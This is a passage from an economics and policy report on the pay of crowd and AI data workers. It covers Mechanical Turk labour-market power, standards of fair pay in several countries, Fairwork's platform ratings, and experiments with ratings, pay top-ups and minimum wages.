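Workers can only switch to better tasks if they can find them, and Mechanical Turk made that hard. Kingsley, Gray and Suri (2015), in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets*, posted a small mapping task for five weeks in 2014 and asked people how they had found it. Almost half of the 4,856 responses came through online forums. Kingsley and colleagues take this as a sign that the site's own search was inadequate and that the work of recruitment was falling on workers. Requesters could see each worker's approval rating, but workers had no official record of which requesters rejected work unfairly or ignored messages. Workers also could not sort tasks by hourly pay.

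Workers also have different tastes. Someone who enjoys surveys and hates transcription may not switch for an extra cent, and a requester can't tell who would. Dube and colleagues consider this the most convincing explanation, given how many requesters there were. But they point out that it is mathematically equivalent to one in which workers care mainly about pay and find it too much trouble to work out which task is best. Better information would help workers who have trouble comparing tasks far more than those with different tastes, and researchers can't distinguish the two from acceptance rates alone.

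The third proposed source of employers' power is concentration. In listings from a single day in August 2014, Kingsley and colleagues found that 10% of requesters had posted 98–99% of the tasks. But 10% can still be many employers. In Hara and colleagues' logs, it would be about 2,000. Dube and colleagues add that concentration is a poor measure of power, since some requesters may have more useful work to offer. Kingsley and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't show requesters paid less than the work was worth.

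A standard formula in Caldwell and colleagues' review suggests that size alone can't explain an elasticity of 0.1. If workers know about every job and care only about pay, an employer's elasticity is

elasticity of the whole market / employer's share of the work

The largest requester in Hara and colleagues' logs had about 11% of the recorded tasks, so its elasticity would be about nine times the market's. A requester with 1% of the work would have an elasticity 100 times the market's. Ordinary requesters would have an elasticity as low as 0.1 only if the workforce barely responded to pay.

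Dube and colleagues suggest that the site may have stayed this way because Amazon gained by favouring requesters, who were more likely than workers to leave if they disliked the terms. Suresh Naidu, one of the four researchers, similarly says in an interview, Good Authority's *Online labor markets may look competitive. They aren’t* (2018), that employers are usually harder for a platform to find than workers, and that many small design decisions add up to an advantage for employers. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers don't test it.

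On other platforms, similar obstacles have helped workers. In *Who Benefits from Online Gig Economy Platforms?*, Stanton and Thomas (2025) studied short-term remote work on a platform where workers bid for jobs. Although there were many more job seekers than jobs, workers received a substantial share of the gains. They explain that employers found searching difficult and workers weren't interchangeable, so workers could charge well above their costs. Difficult searching and varied preferences seem to benefit whichever side names the price, which on Mechanical Turk was the requester.

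### Comparison with other employers, including AI data firms

Most employers seem to have less power than the Mechanical Turk estimate implies. Caldwell and colleagues collected 73 studies from many countries and industries. The median elasticity is 1.9, which under the basic rule means pay of about 66% of the value of extra output. Half of the studies fall between 1.2 and 3.7, and a tenth are at or below 0.4. (Two of the review's three authors, Dube and Naidu, also worked on the Mechanical Turk paper.)

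An elasticity of 0.1 is therefore among the lowest in the literature. But a study of nurses at US Veterans Affairs hospitals also estimated it at 0.1, using pay rises that a 1990 law required at those hospitals but not at others nearby.

Some of the variation comes from method. In *Monopsony in Labor Markets*, an earlier analysis of 1,320 estimates, Sokolova and Sorensen (2020) found that studies which directly measure how labour responds to pay get smaller elasticities than those that infer it from how pay varies with employment. The Mechanical Turk estimates all use the direct method. Elasticities also vary with the period studied. Caldwell and colleagues cite research in which the long-run elasticity was more than three times the short-run one, because people take time to change jobs. Workers on Mechanical Turk could change tasks in seconds, but a requester's reputation for good pay would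 have taken longer to spread, and a one-off experiment can't measure the effect of that reputation.

None of the studies in the review appears to be about a firm that supplies AI training data, and the Mechanical Turk figure can't simply be applied to such firms. Data workers at expert marketplaces choose weeks of work at an hourly rate rather than tasks that pay a few cents, which should make them respond more to pay. But they may have spent unpaid hours on interviews and tests for one platform and would have to repeat them at the next, which makes it harder to leave. Platforms advertise widely different rates for the same profession, as one would expect if workers can't easily move to the best payer, but the gaps could also reflect differences in country, skill and type of work.

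At an outsourcing firm, the value of extra output in the formula is what the client pays the firm for it. A low wage might come from the firm's power over its workers or from the client's power over the firm, and workers can't tell which without knowing the client's price.

Pay cuts like Mercor's could be used to estimate the elasticity. If Mercor invited all of the roughly 5,000 Instagram taggers back at 24% less pay, an elasticity of 0.1 would mean that about 4,870 accepted, an elasticity of one about 3,810, and an elasticity of 5 only about 1,280. Mercor presumably knows how many accepted. Even that count might not give an accurate estimate, because some people may have returned only until they found something better, and others may have left because the first project ended so suddenly.

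## Standards for judging whether the pay is fair

People who disagree about whether data workers' pay is fair often accept the same wage figure but compare it with different standards. By law, a general labourer in Nairobi must earn at least about 72 cents an hour, and most employees in the United States at least $7.25. A data worker on $2 an hour, roughly the median in Hara and colleagues' logs, earns nearly three times the Nairobi minimum and just over a quarter of the American one.

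### The standards and who uses them

The minimum wage where the worker lives is probably the most common standard. Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, uses it to rate online work platforms. When the project asked 448 workers which right mattered most to them, a third chose earning at least their local minimum wage.

The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) also states that workers' terms should preferably follow the law of the country where they do the work. But it requires a minimum wage only for platform workers who are employees, and governments need only consider one for the rest. The Convention binds only countries that ratify it, and it takes effect a year after the first two have ratified it.

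A local standard assumes that the government has set a reasonable minimum. It also allows two people to earn very different amounts for the same task. In *Data Work in Egypt*, one worker said that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 overseas.

Others use the minimum wage where the requester is. The NeurIPS checklist for machine-learning papers refers to the minimum wage in the data collector's country. This standard is meant to stop a firm from escaping its own country's rules by hiring over the internet. Fairwork paid its own survey respondents at least the British minimum wage, although it holds platforms only to the minimum where each worker lives.

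The requester's standard would, oddly, let an Indian firm hire an American for less than a dollar an hour. It could also hurt some of the people it is meant to protect, because an American firm that had to pay $7.25 everywhere would have less reason to hire in Kenya.

A living wage is what a full-time worker needs to keep a household at a basic but decent standard. Unions and campaigners often prefer it because legal minimums can be too low to live on. Calculating it requires deciding how many people the wage must support and how many of them work. The usual assumption of full-time hours is a bigger problem for crowd work, because many crowd workers can't get enough work to fill those hours.

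Economists usually start by comparing the pay with the worker's next best option. If someone would otherwise earn $1.50 an hour, or nothing, $2 makes them better off. This benchmark is close to the reservation wage that Horton and Chilton measured. It takes the worker's alternatives as given, so the fewer they have, the less a job must pay to count as fair.

The last standard is the value of the work to the requester. Dube and colleagues used it when they estimated that workers on Mechanical Turk received less than 20% of the value they produced. It is the only one of these standards that accounts for the requester's gain, and it is the hardest to apply because requesters rarely reveal that gain.

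### What $2 an hour means in three countries

Minimum wage laws mostly cover employees, so a contractor on a platform usually has no legal right to the minimum wage. It still shows what a government considers the least an employer should pay.

India has no single minimum wage. The national government sets rates for employers such as railways, mines and banks, and the states set them for most others. The national government's rates have ranged from 478 rupees ($5.14) to 1,098 rupees a day since April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *India Updates Central Sphere Minimum Wages April 1, 2026* (2026). The Ministry of Labour and Employment's *The Code on Wages (Central) Rules, 2026* (2026) sets a normal day at eight hours for workers on daily pay, so the range is about $0.64 to $1.48 an hour.

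Kenya's minimum wage depends on occupation and place. For a general labourer in Nairobi and four other cities, it is 18,047.40 shillings a month (Lawi, *COTU backs new wage rise as businesses brace for higher labour costs*, 2026), or about $140 at the exchange rate implied by Remote People's *Minimum Wage in Kenya* (2026). The normal week is 45 hours, or 195 hours a month (WageIndicator, *Minimum Wage*, 2026), so this is 72 cents an hour. In small towns and rural areas, the minimum is 9,268 shillings a month (People Daily, *Govt approves 12 per cent wage increase for house helps, watchmen and gardeners*), or 37 cents an hour.

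However, Kenya also sets separate hourly rates, which are higher than monthly pay divided by hours. Figures from WageIndicator (2025) show a minimum of 271.36 shillings an hour for a grade II artisan, a skilled manual worker, but 29,542.36 shillings a month, which works out at about 152 an hour. Using the same ratio, a general labourer on hourly pay would get about $1.29. The artisan's hourly rate was already about $2.10 before the increase in 2026. So $2 is well above the Kenyan minimum if data work counts as general labour, but below it if it counts as skilled work paid by the hour. (None of these rates includes the housing allowance, which is extra.)

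| Compared with | United States | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage where the worker lives | Below ($7.25) | Above ($0.64–1.48) | Above for a general labourer ($0.72–1.29), below for some skilled work |
| Minimum wage of an American requester | Below | Below | Below |
| Living wage | Far below | Depends on hours and household | Depends on hours and household |
| Next best option | Below any legal hourly job, above nothing | Above many manual jobs | Above minimum-wage labour |
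| Share of the value produced | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

For Americans, $2 an hour is too low by every standard that gives a definite answer, except for people who would otherwise earn nothing. Working 40 hours a week for 52 weeks at that rate would bring in only $4,160 a year.

In India and Kenya, whether the pay is fair depends on the standard used. A Kenyan who could get 45 hours of work a week at $2 an hour would earn $390 a month, or about 50,000 shillings, which could meet a modest household's needs. But respondents in Egypt averaged only 12.3 hours a week on platforms. A Kenyan working those hours at $2 an hour would earn about $107 a month, less than the minimum wage for a full-time labourer in Nairobi.

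Workers in the Egyptian survey earned an average of $1.22 an hour, more than the country's average hourly pay, which *Data Work in Egypt* puts at $1.01. But their average monthly income from platforms was $58.76, less than half the monthly minimum wage of about $149. They had too few hours of platform work to live on, and nearly half of them had another job.

Lower prices explain some of the difference in pay between countries, but pay can still be low after adjusting for them. In the ILO's 2017 figures, a dollar bought over three times as much in India as in the United States. Two dollars an hour in India would buy about as much as $6.70 an hour in America, which is still below the American minimum wage.

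Knowing which country a worker lives in doesn't tell us what share of the work's value they receive. If an hour of typing up receipts is worth $10 to the firm, a worker paid $2 for that hour gets a fifth of the value, whether they live in Nairobi or New York.

### The argument that low pay can be acceptable

Crowd work is voluntary, so people who take a ten-cent task presumably prefer it to whatever else they could do with the time. Taking the task away would leave them with an option they had already rejected. This is the strongest argument for leaving low-paid crowd work alone, and it doesn't depend on $2 being a good wage.

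This argument is most convincing where local pay is low. *Decent Work and the Digital Gig Economy* (Heeks, 2017), an overview of the benefits and harms of online work, and a 2021 study by Janine Berg and Uma Rani both report that workers in developing countries can earn more than their national average. In rural India, one alternative is the government's job guarantee, which pays an average of 327.4 rupees a day, about $3.50, according to Outlook Business' *Centre sets ₹300 wage floor, 125-day job guarantee under new rural scheme* (2026). Someone with internet access and a steady supply of tasks at $2 an hour would earn that in under two hours, without doing manual work. The guarantee also covers only 125 days a year per household, so it isn't a full-time alternative.

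Workers also get benefits besides money, such as flexibility. Fairwork's report describes Abdi, a Kenyan student who started on Remotasks and later moved to Fiverr and other sites. The work paid for his degree, and he valued being able to choose his hours and work from anywhere. Even AWU-CWA and TechEquity, which campaign for better pay, acknowledge that American data workers value flexible and accessible work.

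Ordinary jobs also involve unpaid time, which a fair comparison with crowd work should count. A shop assistant who earns $7.25 an hour for eight hours and spends two hours commuting makes $58 in ten hours, or $5.80 an hour, before bus fares.

The claim that flexibility makes up the whole difference is harder to defend. Mas and Pallais (2017), in *Valuing Alternative Work Arrangements*, offered applicants for American call-centre jobs different combinations of pay and conditions. The average applicant would give up 8% of pay to work from home and 20% to avoid a schedule that the employer set at short notice. Taking the combined 28% off $7.25 leaves $5.22, so an American earning $2 an hour would have to value flexibility much more than the average applicant did.

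Some people do crowd work in time they couldn't sell to another employer. A parent who can't leave the house, or someone whose illness rules out fixed shifts, may have no $7.25-an-hour job to give up. Others work in short gaps, such as the 20 minutes before a bus arrives, that are too short for a shift in a shop. But most respondents in the ILO's 2017 survey wanted more crowd work than they could get, so they weren't just filling spare time. And most of the Mechanical Turk workers in the 2023 survey mentioned earlier set their minimum pay to match what they could earn elsewhere, which suggests they weren't accepting much lower pay in return for flexibility.

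### What workers know, and what else they can do

The argument from choice works best when people know what they are choosing, and someone who accepts a ten-cent task may not have agreed to work for $2 an hour. On Mechanical Turk, workers saw a reward of ten cents, not an hourly wage, and couldn't know in advance whether the task would break or the requester would reject their work. Few of the American data workers in AWU-CWA and TechEquity's survey had ever calculated their hourly pay with waiting time included.

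Unpaid waiting also makes the work less flexible. Alejandra, a data worker in Peru whom Fairwork interviewed, hoped to earn $10 to $15 a day on Appen for six to nine hours' work, or $1.11 to $2.50 an hour. Some days she earned only $1 or $3. Appen did not fix her hours, and she had set aside the daytime for the work, but tasks sometimes didn't appear until six in the evening, so she kept checking her phone and at times worked past two in the morning.

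Many workers depend on their income from online platforms. It was the main source of income for 58% of the 776 people who answered Fairwork's survey. In Egypt, three quarters of respondents depended on platforms to pay their bills, and 83% gave financial necessity as their main reason for the work. People recruited for surveys may be more committed to platform work than the average user, so these shares could be too high for platforms as a whole. In the ILO's 2017 figures, only about 32% of workers had platforms as their main source of income.

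Workers' dependence on the income can be used to argue that the pay is fair or that it is unfair. A person who needs the money for rent gains more from a $2 task than someone who does it for fun, so losing the task would hurt them more. But they are also less able to refuse a bad offer. BMZ Digital.Global's *What if decent work was universal?* describes microtask workers as typically young, educated people who struggle to find suitable local jobs and rely on this work without earning a secure living from it. Their next best option may be so poor that preferring microtasks to it is weak evidence that the pay is fair.

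Accepting $2 for a task also doesn't show that a worker would oppose a higher minimum. They might reasonably take the task today and vote for a rule that raised the pay to $4. The rule would leave them worse off only if it reduced the work available to them enough to outweigh the higher pay.

### Whether a deal that benefits both sides can exploit one of them

The philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can be unfair even when both sides agree to it and benefit from it. Suppose a driver stuck in the snow at night pays $500 for a tow that normally costs $100. The driver agrees to the price and is better off than without the tow. On Wertheimer's account, the tow company may still have taken unfair advantage, because the price is far above what informed people under no special pressure would agree on in a competitive market.

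Both sides can gain from a deal even if one gains much more than the other. For example, if a worker could otherwise earn $1.50 an hour and an hour of their typing is worth $10 to a requester, any wage between those figures makes both better off, and together they gain $8.50. At $2 an hour, the worker gets 50 cents of this and the requester gets $8.

Wertheimer's test of fairness is the competitive price, not an equal split. If many requesters valued the typing at $10 and had to compete for workers, they would bid the wage up towards $10, so $2 would be exploitative. If the work were worth only $2.20 to any of them, $2 would be close to the competitive wage and probably fair by his test, even if it bought very little.

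The estimate by Dube and colleagues would put Mechanical Turk nearer the $10 case, since a worker who earns $2 and gets less than 20% of the value must be producing more than $10. But that estimate assumes that requesters fully used their power over pay, which is doubtful. Wertheimer's test is therefore hard to apply to this market, though it is clear in theory. Many critics of crowd work would also object that the test allows wages nobody can live on, as long as competition sets them.

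Matt Zwolinski defends low-paid work more strongly in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007). He argues that workers' choice to accept a sweatshop job matters morally, both because it is theirs to make and because it is evidence of what they prefer. Governments and boycotters who block the deal override that choice and may leave the workers worse off. The argument applies even more directly to online tasks, which people can turn down one at a time.

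Zwolinski has also defended what Wertheimer called the nonworseness claim, which holds that if a firm does nothing wrong by not hiring someone, it can't be worse to hire them on terms they accept and benefit from. A company that pays a Kenyan $2 an hour has done more for that person than one that never hired anyone in Kenya, yet critics usually condemn only the first company.

This is a good objection, but it may also excuse pay that is clearly unfair. An employer has no duty to hire anyone, but if it hires a man and a woman for the same work and pays the woman half as much because of her sex, it has wronged her, even if she prefers the job to unemployment. So an employer can sometimes act worse by making a beneficial offer than by making none. Defenders of low pay still need to show that a $2 wage isn't one of these cases.

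The objection is more persuasive as a warning about remedies. Wertheimer distinguished calling a deal exploitative from justifying a ban on it. Someone can think a requester should pay more than $2 and still oppose a rule that would make the requester leave.

### How Fairwork scores pay

Fairwork uses the local minimum wage as a pass-or-fail test for platforms. It gives each platform up to ten points, two each for pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A platform can get the second point in a category only if it has the first. The researchers use public documents, information from managers and a worker survey, and award a point only when they have clear evidence.

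To earn the first pay point, a platform must ensure that clients can't avoid paying for completed work, that payments arrive on time, and that workers can withdraw them regularly in a national currency. To earn the second, it must ensure that workers earn at least their local minimum wage after costs such as platform fees. It must also give them a reasonable estimate of how long a task will take before they accept it.

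Where platforms pay by the task, at least 85% of workers must reach the minimum. Fairwork calculates the lowest acceptable price as

F = M / (A / 1.2)

where M is the local minimum wage per hour and A is the number of tasks that workers complete in an average hour. Dividing A by 1.2 makes allowance for slower, less experienced workers. For the receipts job, A is 90 and the American minimum is $7.25, so F is $7.25 / 75, or 9.7 cents. The firm's ten cents would pass.

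But the worker in the original example earned only $4.56 an hour at that price. The formula seems to count only the time between starting and submitting a task. At a price of exactly F, a worker of average speed earns 1.2 times the minimum wage while on task. The ILO found 20 unpaid minutes for every paid hour, which would lower this to 0.9 times the minimum. If A covered all working time, the example worker's 57 paid receipts in 75 minutes would make A 45.6 an hour, and the firm would have to pay about 19 cents per receipt.

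Fairwork deals with unpaid time mainly in its standard for conditions, which gives a platform a point for managing the supply of work and workers. Remotasks, for example, began paying for time spent loading and reviewing tasks before annotation, and Prolific pays participants for pre-screening. These changes are useful, but a platform can get the point without showing how much unpaid time remains.

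The 2025 ratings, Fairwork's latest for online work, cover 16 platforms:

| Platform | Total out of 10 | Point for paying for all completed work | Point for the local minimum wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComeUp, Elharefa, Translated | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Terawork | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| Creative Words | 7 | No | No |
| Prolific | 5 | Yes | No |
| SoyFreelancer | 4 | Yes | No |
| Appen | 3 | No | No |
| Fiverr, Remotasks | 2 | No | No |
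| Clickworker | 1 | Yes | No |
| PeoplePerHour, Upwork | 1 | No | No |
| Freelancer, Mechanical Turk, Microworkers | 0 | No | No |

A missing point means Fairwork lacked evidence, and doesn't prove that workers earned less than the minimum. Appen supplied evidence of a minimum wage policy but couldn't get the point for it because it had missed the point for reliable payment. The total score is also a poor guide to pay, since Creative Words scored seven without either pay point.

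Platforms can qualify for Fairwork's minimum wage point with a policy instead of earnings data. The platform Translated has no formal policy but showed that most of its workers earned more than their local minimum wage. ComeUp, Elharefa and Terawork adopted minimum wage policies after talking to Fairwork. Elharefa, an Egyptian freelancing site, rose from one point to eight after making 14 changes to its terms. Fairwork warns that someone needs to check whether these new rules help workers in practice.

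In the worker survey, 31.2% of respondents had experienced non-payment and 38% late payment, and 40% didn't know they could appeal against decisions. The sample isn't representative, and the published totals don't show how these problems varied between high- and low-scoring platforms.

The top scores have risen. In Fairwork's second set of ratings for online work, from 2022, the best of 15 platforms scored seven. The list of platforms has since changed and Fairwork updated its criteria in 2024, so those scores aren't directly comparable with the latest ones. Eight platforms made 56 changes between the previous report, in July 2023, and the 2025 ratings. Scale AI, which owns Remotasks, complained that the evaluation was still "overly subjective in key areas" and didn't fully reflect its improvements, including base payouts meant to reduce unpaid time. Scale AI could have answered the question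 about pay more directly by publishing what its workers earned per hour, including waiting time.

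## Trials of ways to raise pay

Researchers have tried to raise crowd workers' pay by helping them find better-paid tasks and by making requesters pay more. A worker who learns to find these tasks earns more, but requesters may spend no more in total. Other workers would have done the tasks anyway, so they lose that work. A top-up or a minimum wage can raise pay for everyone, unless requesters respond by buying less work.

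### Ratings of requesters

Many workers on Mechanical Turk used Turkopticon, a free browser plugin that volunteers maintained. It showed other workers' scores for each requester's pay, fairness, promptness and communication next to that requester's tasks. *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?* (Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov, 2020) reports that 8,734 workers had reviewed 23,031 requesters by November 2013. Reviewers were not paid, and a good review could leave them with less work by sending others to the same tasks.

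Benson and colleagues tested whether ratings affected how fast requesters got work done. They opened 36 requester accounts and gave 12 of them good reviews, 12 bad reviews and 12 none, using text from real reviews. Over three days the accounts took turns, an hour at a time, to offer 20 cents for picking out the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt. Accounts with good reviews got work about 50% faster than those with none and about twice as fast as those with bad ones. Accuracy was much the same for all three. (On the third day a worker spotted the fake reviews and warned others on Reddit, but the ranking was the same without the last 12 hours.)

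The researchers estimate that a badly rated requester would have had to pay 59 cents to get work done as fast as a well-rated one paying 20 cents. This gives requesters a reason to treat workers well. But well-rated requesters can also fill tasks for less, so a good reputation doesn't necessarily lead to higher pay.

A second experiment measured what workers could gain. One research assistant chose tasks from requesters with good, bad or no ratings, and another did the tasks without knowing the ratings.

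| Requester's rating | Share of work rejected | Average hourly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.3% | $2.83 |
| None | 4.3% | $1.96 |
| Bad | 7.1% | $1.99 |

Working only for well-rated requesters therefore paid about 40% more per hour, though still far less than the US minimum wage. Well-rated and badly rated requesters advertised almost the same reward, 28 cents a task on average, but the badly rated requesters' tasks took much longer. Benson and colleagues attribute about 80% of the pay gap to longer tasks and 20% to rejections. The hourly figures come from one person's work on 482 tasks and leave out the time a second assistant spent finding them.

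Ratings could also raise pay for everyone if they stopped requesters from cheating. In the researchers' model, a requester who refuses to pay saves money once but loses future workers who find out. The highest pay that a requester can credibly promise is

w = y × [1 − (1 − δ) / (p + v − pv)]

Here y is the value of the work, p is the share of workers who see the ratings, and v is the chance that a worker who doesn't see them knows the requester's record anyway. δ is how much the requester values next period's profit relative to this period's. Suppose a typed receipt is worth 12 cents, δ is 0.9 and v is 0.2. If nobody sees the ratings, a promise of more than 6 cents isn't credible, because the requester would gain more by cheating. If half of workers see them, the limit rises to 10 cents. These are upper limits, and a requester in the model may pay less.

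Benson and colleagues also studied seven periods when Turkopticon's servers were down, for about ten hours each on average. Among requesters with good ratings, little-known ones lost workers during the outages and well-known ones gained them. Requesters with bad ratings were largely unaffected. So the plugin helped workers find decent requesters they didn't already know. The researchers could see only promised pay during the outages, so they couldn't tell whether workers earned less. None of their three tests shows whether Turkopticon raised average pay across the site.

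### Teaching novices to choose like high earners

Plenty of badly paid workers already used rating tools, so Savage, Chiang and colleagues (2020), in *Becoming the Super Turker*, tested whether novices would earn more if they used them as successful workers did. They surveyed "Super Turkers", workers who had done over 10,000 tasks and earned more than the US minimum wage, and turned 68 usable answers into three rules:

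1. Work for requesters who pay over $8.29 an hour according to TurkerView, another rating site.
2. If TurkerView has no figure, work for those with a fairness score above 3.69 on Turkopticon.
3. If neither site has a rating, do tasks with a reward above 23 cents.

The experiment ran for 12 days in October 2018 with 100 workers who had each completed fewer than 500 tasks. For the first six days, everyone worked as usual while a plugin recorded their activity. Half of the workers then got the rules, along with 50 cents for reading them and ten cents each time they followed the rules and finished the task. The wage figures exclude these payments.

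| Group | Workers analysed | Median hourly wage, before and after | Mean hourly wage, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given the rules | 21 | $2.16, $1.93 | $1.95, $2.20 |
| Control | 11 | $1.55, $1.19 | $3.00, $1.17 |

Savage and colleagues conclude that the rules helped novices to earn more, but at best the rules limited a fall in pay. The change in wages differed significantly between the groups, mainly because the control group's pay fell. The guided group's median wage fell too, though the change in its wages was not significant. Workers took longer to find tasks in the second period, which suggests there were fewer tasks for novices.

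The comparison is also no longer properly randomised. Fifty-one people removed the plugin before the second period, including 32 of the 50 in the control group. The researchers then dropped guided workers who hadn't followed the rules and control workers who were already choosing work that way. (By the paper's counts, this should leave 30 people, not 32.) Workers who followed the rules may have had more time or better qualifications, and might have earned more without any advice. A fairer test would compare everyone who was given the rules with everyone who wasn't, whether or not they followed them.

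There is stronger evidence that the rules pick out better-paid tasks. Tasks that met them paid a median of $7.04 an hour, compared with $3.27 for the rest. They typically took 61 seconds to find, compared with nine for other tasks, but even with search time included they paid $4.12 an hour, compared with $2.13. This doesn't mean every worker could have earned $4.12, since fewer than half of the tasks that novices submitted met the rules, and the good tasks would have run out sooner if everyone had followed the rules.

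### Topping up the pay for a task

Fair Work, a tool that Whiting, Hugh and Bernstein introduced in 2019, raises what the requester pays. (It is unrelated to the Fairwork ratings.) A requester adds one line of code to a task on Mechanical Turk. Workers then report how long the task took, and the tool combines their answers and pays a bonus if the reward comes to less than a chosen minimum wage. In the researchers' tests, workers' reports were close to times measured from their behaviour, and the tool estimated the right payment more accurately than requesters did.

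Suppose a task pays ten cents per receipt, and workers report that each receipt takes them a minute. At a minimum of $7.25 an hour, each receipt should pay 12.1 cents, so every worker gets about two cents extra per receipt. This corrects for requesters who underestimate how long a task takes, and workers benefit without having to claim the task before others do.

Fair Work covers only time spent on the task. The worker in the original receipts example made $9.00 an hour while typing, so Fair Work would add nothing to their effective hourly wage of $4.56. Workers also have a reason to exaggerate their times once they know their answers affect their pay. Combining many answers limits the effect of one dishonest worker, but wouldn't help if most workers rounded up.

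The tool is also voluntary. Savage and colleagues point out that it depends on requesters and platforms wanting to be fair. The lowest-paying requesters probably would not install it.

### A minimum wage on randomly chosen jobs

The best evidence on compulsory pay floors comes from an online market for hourly freelance work. Horton (2017) studied 159,656 job openings there, from programming to data entry, in *Price Floors and Employer Preferences*. Workers applied by naming an hourly wage, and employers chose among them. The platform randomly gave a quarter of the openings a minimum wage of $2, $3 or $4 an hour and left the rest without one. A worker who bid below the minimum got a message to raise the bid. Neither employers nor workers knew about the experiment.

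Across all jobs, the $4 minimum reduced the share of openings that led to a hire from 35% to about 33%. Pay rose by up to 15%. The effects were larger in administrative work, such as data entry, where half of the hired workers had been earning about $4 or less.

| Minimum wage | Change in hourly pay, administrative jobs | Change in hours on administrative jobs that led to a hire |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | Up 15% | Down more than 15% |
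| $3 | Up 25% | Down about 20% |
| $4 | Up nearly 40% | Down about 20% |

With pay up 25% and hours down 20%, a typical job pays the same in total as before. The worker earns it in less time, which is a real gain per hour. However, these hours leave out jobs that nobody got. The appendix to the version that Horton published in 2025 counts those as zero hours, and finds that total hours fell by 26% to 35% in administrative work and by 13% to 19% overall. In administrative work, that is enough to outweigh a 25% rise in hourly pay, so workers as a group probably earned less from these jobs at the $2 and $3 minimums. (The published version uses a narrower set of administrative jobs, so the two sets of figures don't match exactly.)

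Employers also hired different people. Those facing a minimum wage chose workers with higher past earnings and higher usual rates, which Horton uses as signs of productivity. The reason is that an employer with a fixed project cares about the total cost:

cost = w × Y / y

where w is the hourly wage, Y is the size of the project and y is how much the worker does in an hour. Say an employer needs 1,000 receipts typed. One applicant bids $2 an hour and types 50 an hour, so the job takes 20 hours and costs $40. Another bids $4 and types 90 an hour, which takes 11.1 hours and costs $44.44. The employer hires the slower worker. With a $3 minimum, that worker would cost $60, so the employer hires the faster one instead. The hourly wage has doubled, the hours have almost halved, and the employer pays only $4.44 more. The slower worker gets nothing.

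Horton estimates that hiring more productive workers explains about half of the fall in hours, and that part of the fall didn't reduce the amount of work done. The shift to more productive workers happened even where hiring didn't fall, so a study that only counted how many people had jobs would have missed it. On most demographic measures, the workers hired changed only at the highest minimum wage, and then only slightly. Marginal Revolution's *The Minimum Wage in an Online Job Market* (2018) describes a shift in hiring from Bangladesh towards the United States.

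### Floors across a whole platform

After the experiment, the platform introduced a minimum wage for all hourly jobs. The results were similar, with higher pay, fewer hours and more productive workers. The share of openings that led to a hire didn't fall, but Horton (2025) reports that employers posted far fewer jobs that would probably have paid less than the minimum. Employers may have cancelled those jobs or taken them elsewhere. During the earlier experiment, he found no sign that employers were moving to other platforms, and the main rivals had minimum wages of their own.

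Workers who had been charging less than the new minimum raised their bids and were hired less often. *Workers Response to Price Uncompetitiveness* describes another experiment, which Horton and Apostolos Filippas worked on, that measured this drop in hiring. It assigned randomly chosen minimums to individual workers rather than to jobs. Workers who had usually bid below their minimum became 30% less likely to find work. They earned 9% more per hour when they found it, but less overall. They also searched less and were more likely to leave the platform.

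These results matter for the effective hourly wage because people who are hired less often spend more unpaid time applying. For example, a worker on $3 an hour who spends two unpaid hours applying for each ten-hour job effectively earns $2.50 an hour.

- Before: $30 / 12 hours = $2.50 an hour
- With 9% higher pay and a 30% lower chance of success: $32.70 / 12.9 hours = $2.54 an hour

The longer search for work offsets almost all of the pay rise. The loss from a general minimum wage would probably be smaller than in the experiment, where workers with a high individual minimum had to compete with people who could still bid less. After the platform-wide change, when nobody could undercut them, Horton found no evidence that affected workers were more likely to leave or applied for fewer jobs.

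Prolific also has an hourly minimum, which it had raised from $6.50 to $8 by 2024, and it recommended $12. Because the minimum applies to every study on the site, there is no comparison group to show how much work it prevents. It also does not guarantee what participants earn. When the minimum was $6.50, the typical Prolific user in the ILO's survey reported earning less than that even for paid time. Some of that income may have come from other platforms, but studies may also have taken longer than researchers estimated. A minimum for short tasks depends on estimates of how long they take, whereas the platform Horton studied recorded working hours with software.

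### Whether higher pay means less work, or work for different people

Horton's results support the objection that a minimum wage reduces the work available, but not the stronger claim that it eliminates most of that work. Even in jobs likely to pay under $5 an hour, the $4 minimum cut hiring by only about a tenth. Hours fell by much more, but this was partly because faster workers finished sooner.

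The effect could be smaller or larger for microtasks. Workers in Horton's experiments named their own price, and the findings of Stanton and Thomas suggest that employers have less power over pay on platforms where workers do this. On Mechanical Turk the requester set the price, probably often well below what the work was worth, so a requester could pay more and still want all the work done. But a requester with a fixed budget would have to buy less work. If a researcher has $1,000 for labels, doubling the price from 10 to 20 cents halves the number of labels and leaves total pay unchanged. Workers would still gain, because they'd earn the same $1,000 in half the time. None of these trials imposed a minimum across Mechanical Turk, so they don't show which effect would have been larger.

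The risk to slower workers also depends on how people get the work. An expert marketplace that interviews applicants can easily replace a low-paid worker with a more productive one, as Horton's employers did. Most microtasks, by contrast, went to whoever accepted them first, though requesters could still have demanded higher approval ratings. Better pay would also have drawn more competition for each task, which favours people with fast reactions and good software.

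Higher pay may also change who applies, but Horton's first experiment can't show this because applicants didn't know which jobs had a minimum. In *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts* (Herbst, 2025), data-entry workers chose between a piece rate and an hourly wage that Herbst set at random. He found that less productive workers were more likely to want the hourly wage (adverse selection) and that people worked less hard once they had it (moral hazard). An employer who switches from piece rates to hourly pay may therefore get slower work at first. Raising the hourly wage could attract some of the faster workers who would otherwise prefer the piece rate, but the employer would also have to pay everyone else the higher wage.

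## What labour law and court cases show

In Horton's trials, the platform imposed the minimum wage and could apply it to anyone, but a legal minimum wage usually covers only employees. Data workers whom a firm classes as contractors must show that they are really employees before a court will consider whether they earned the minimum.

### Who counts as an employee

In the United States, the Fair Labor Standards Act sets a federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, and workers can't sign away their right to it. The label in a contract therefore doesn't settle a worker's status. Courts look at the "economic reality" of whether a worker depends on the firm for work or is in business for themselves. They consider how much the firm controls the work, whether workers can make a profit or loss through their own decisions, and what workers have invested. They also consider how much skill the work takes,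 how permanent the relationship is and how important the work is to the firm.

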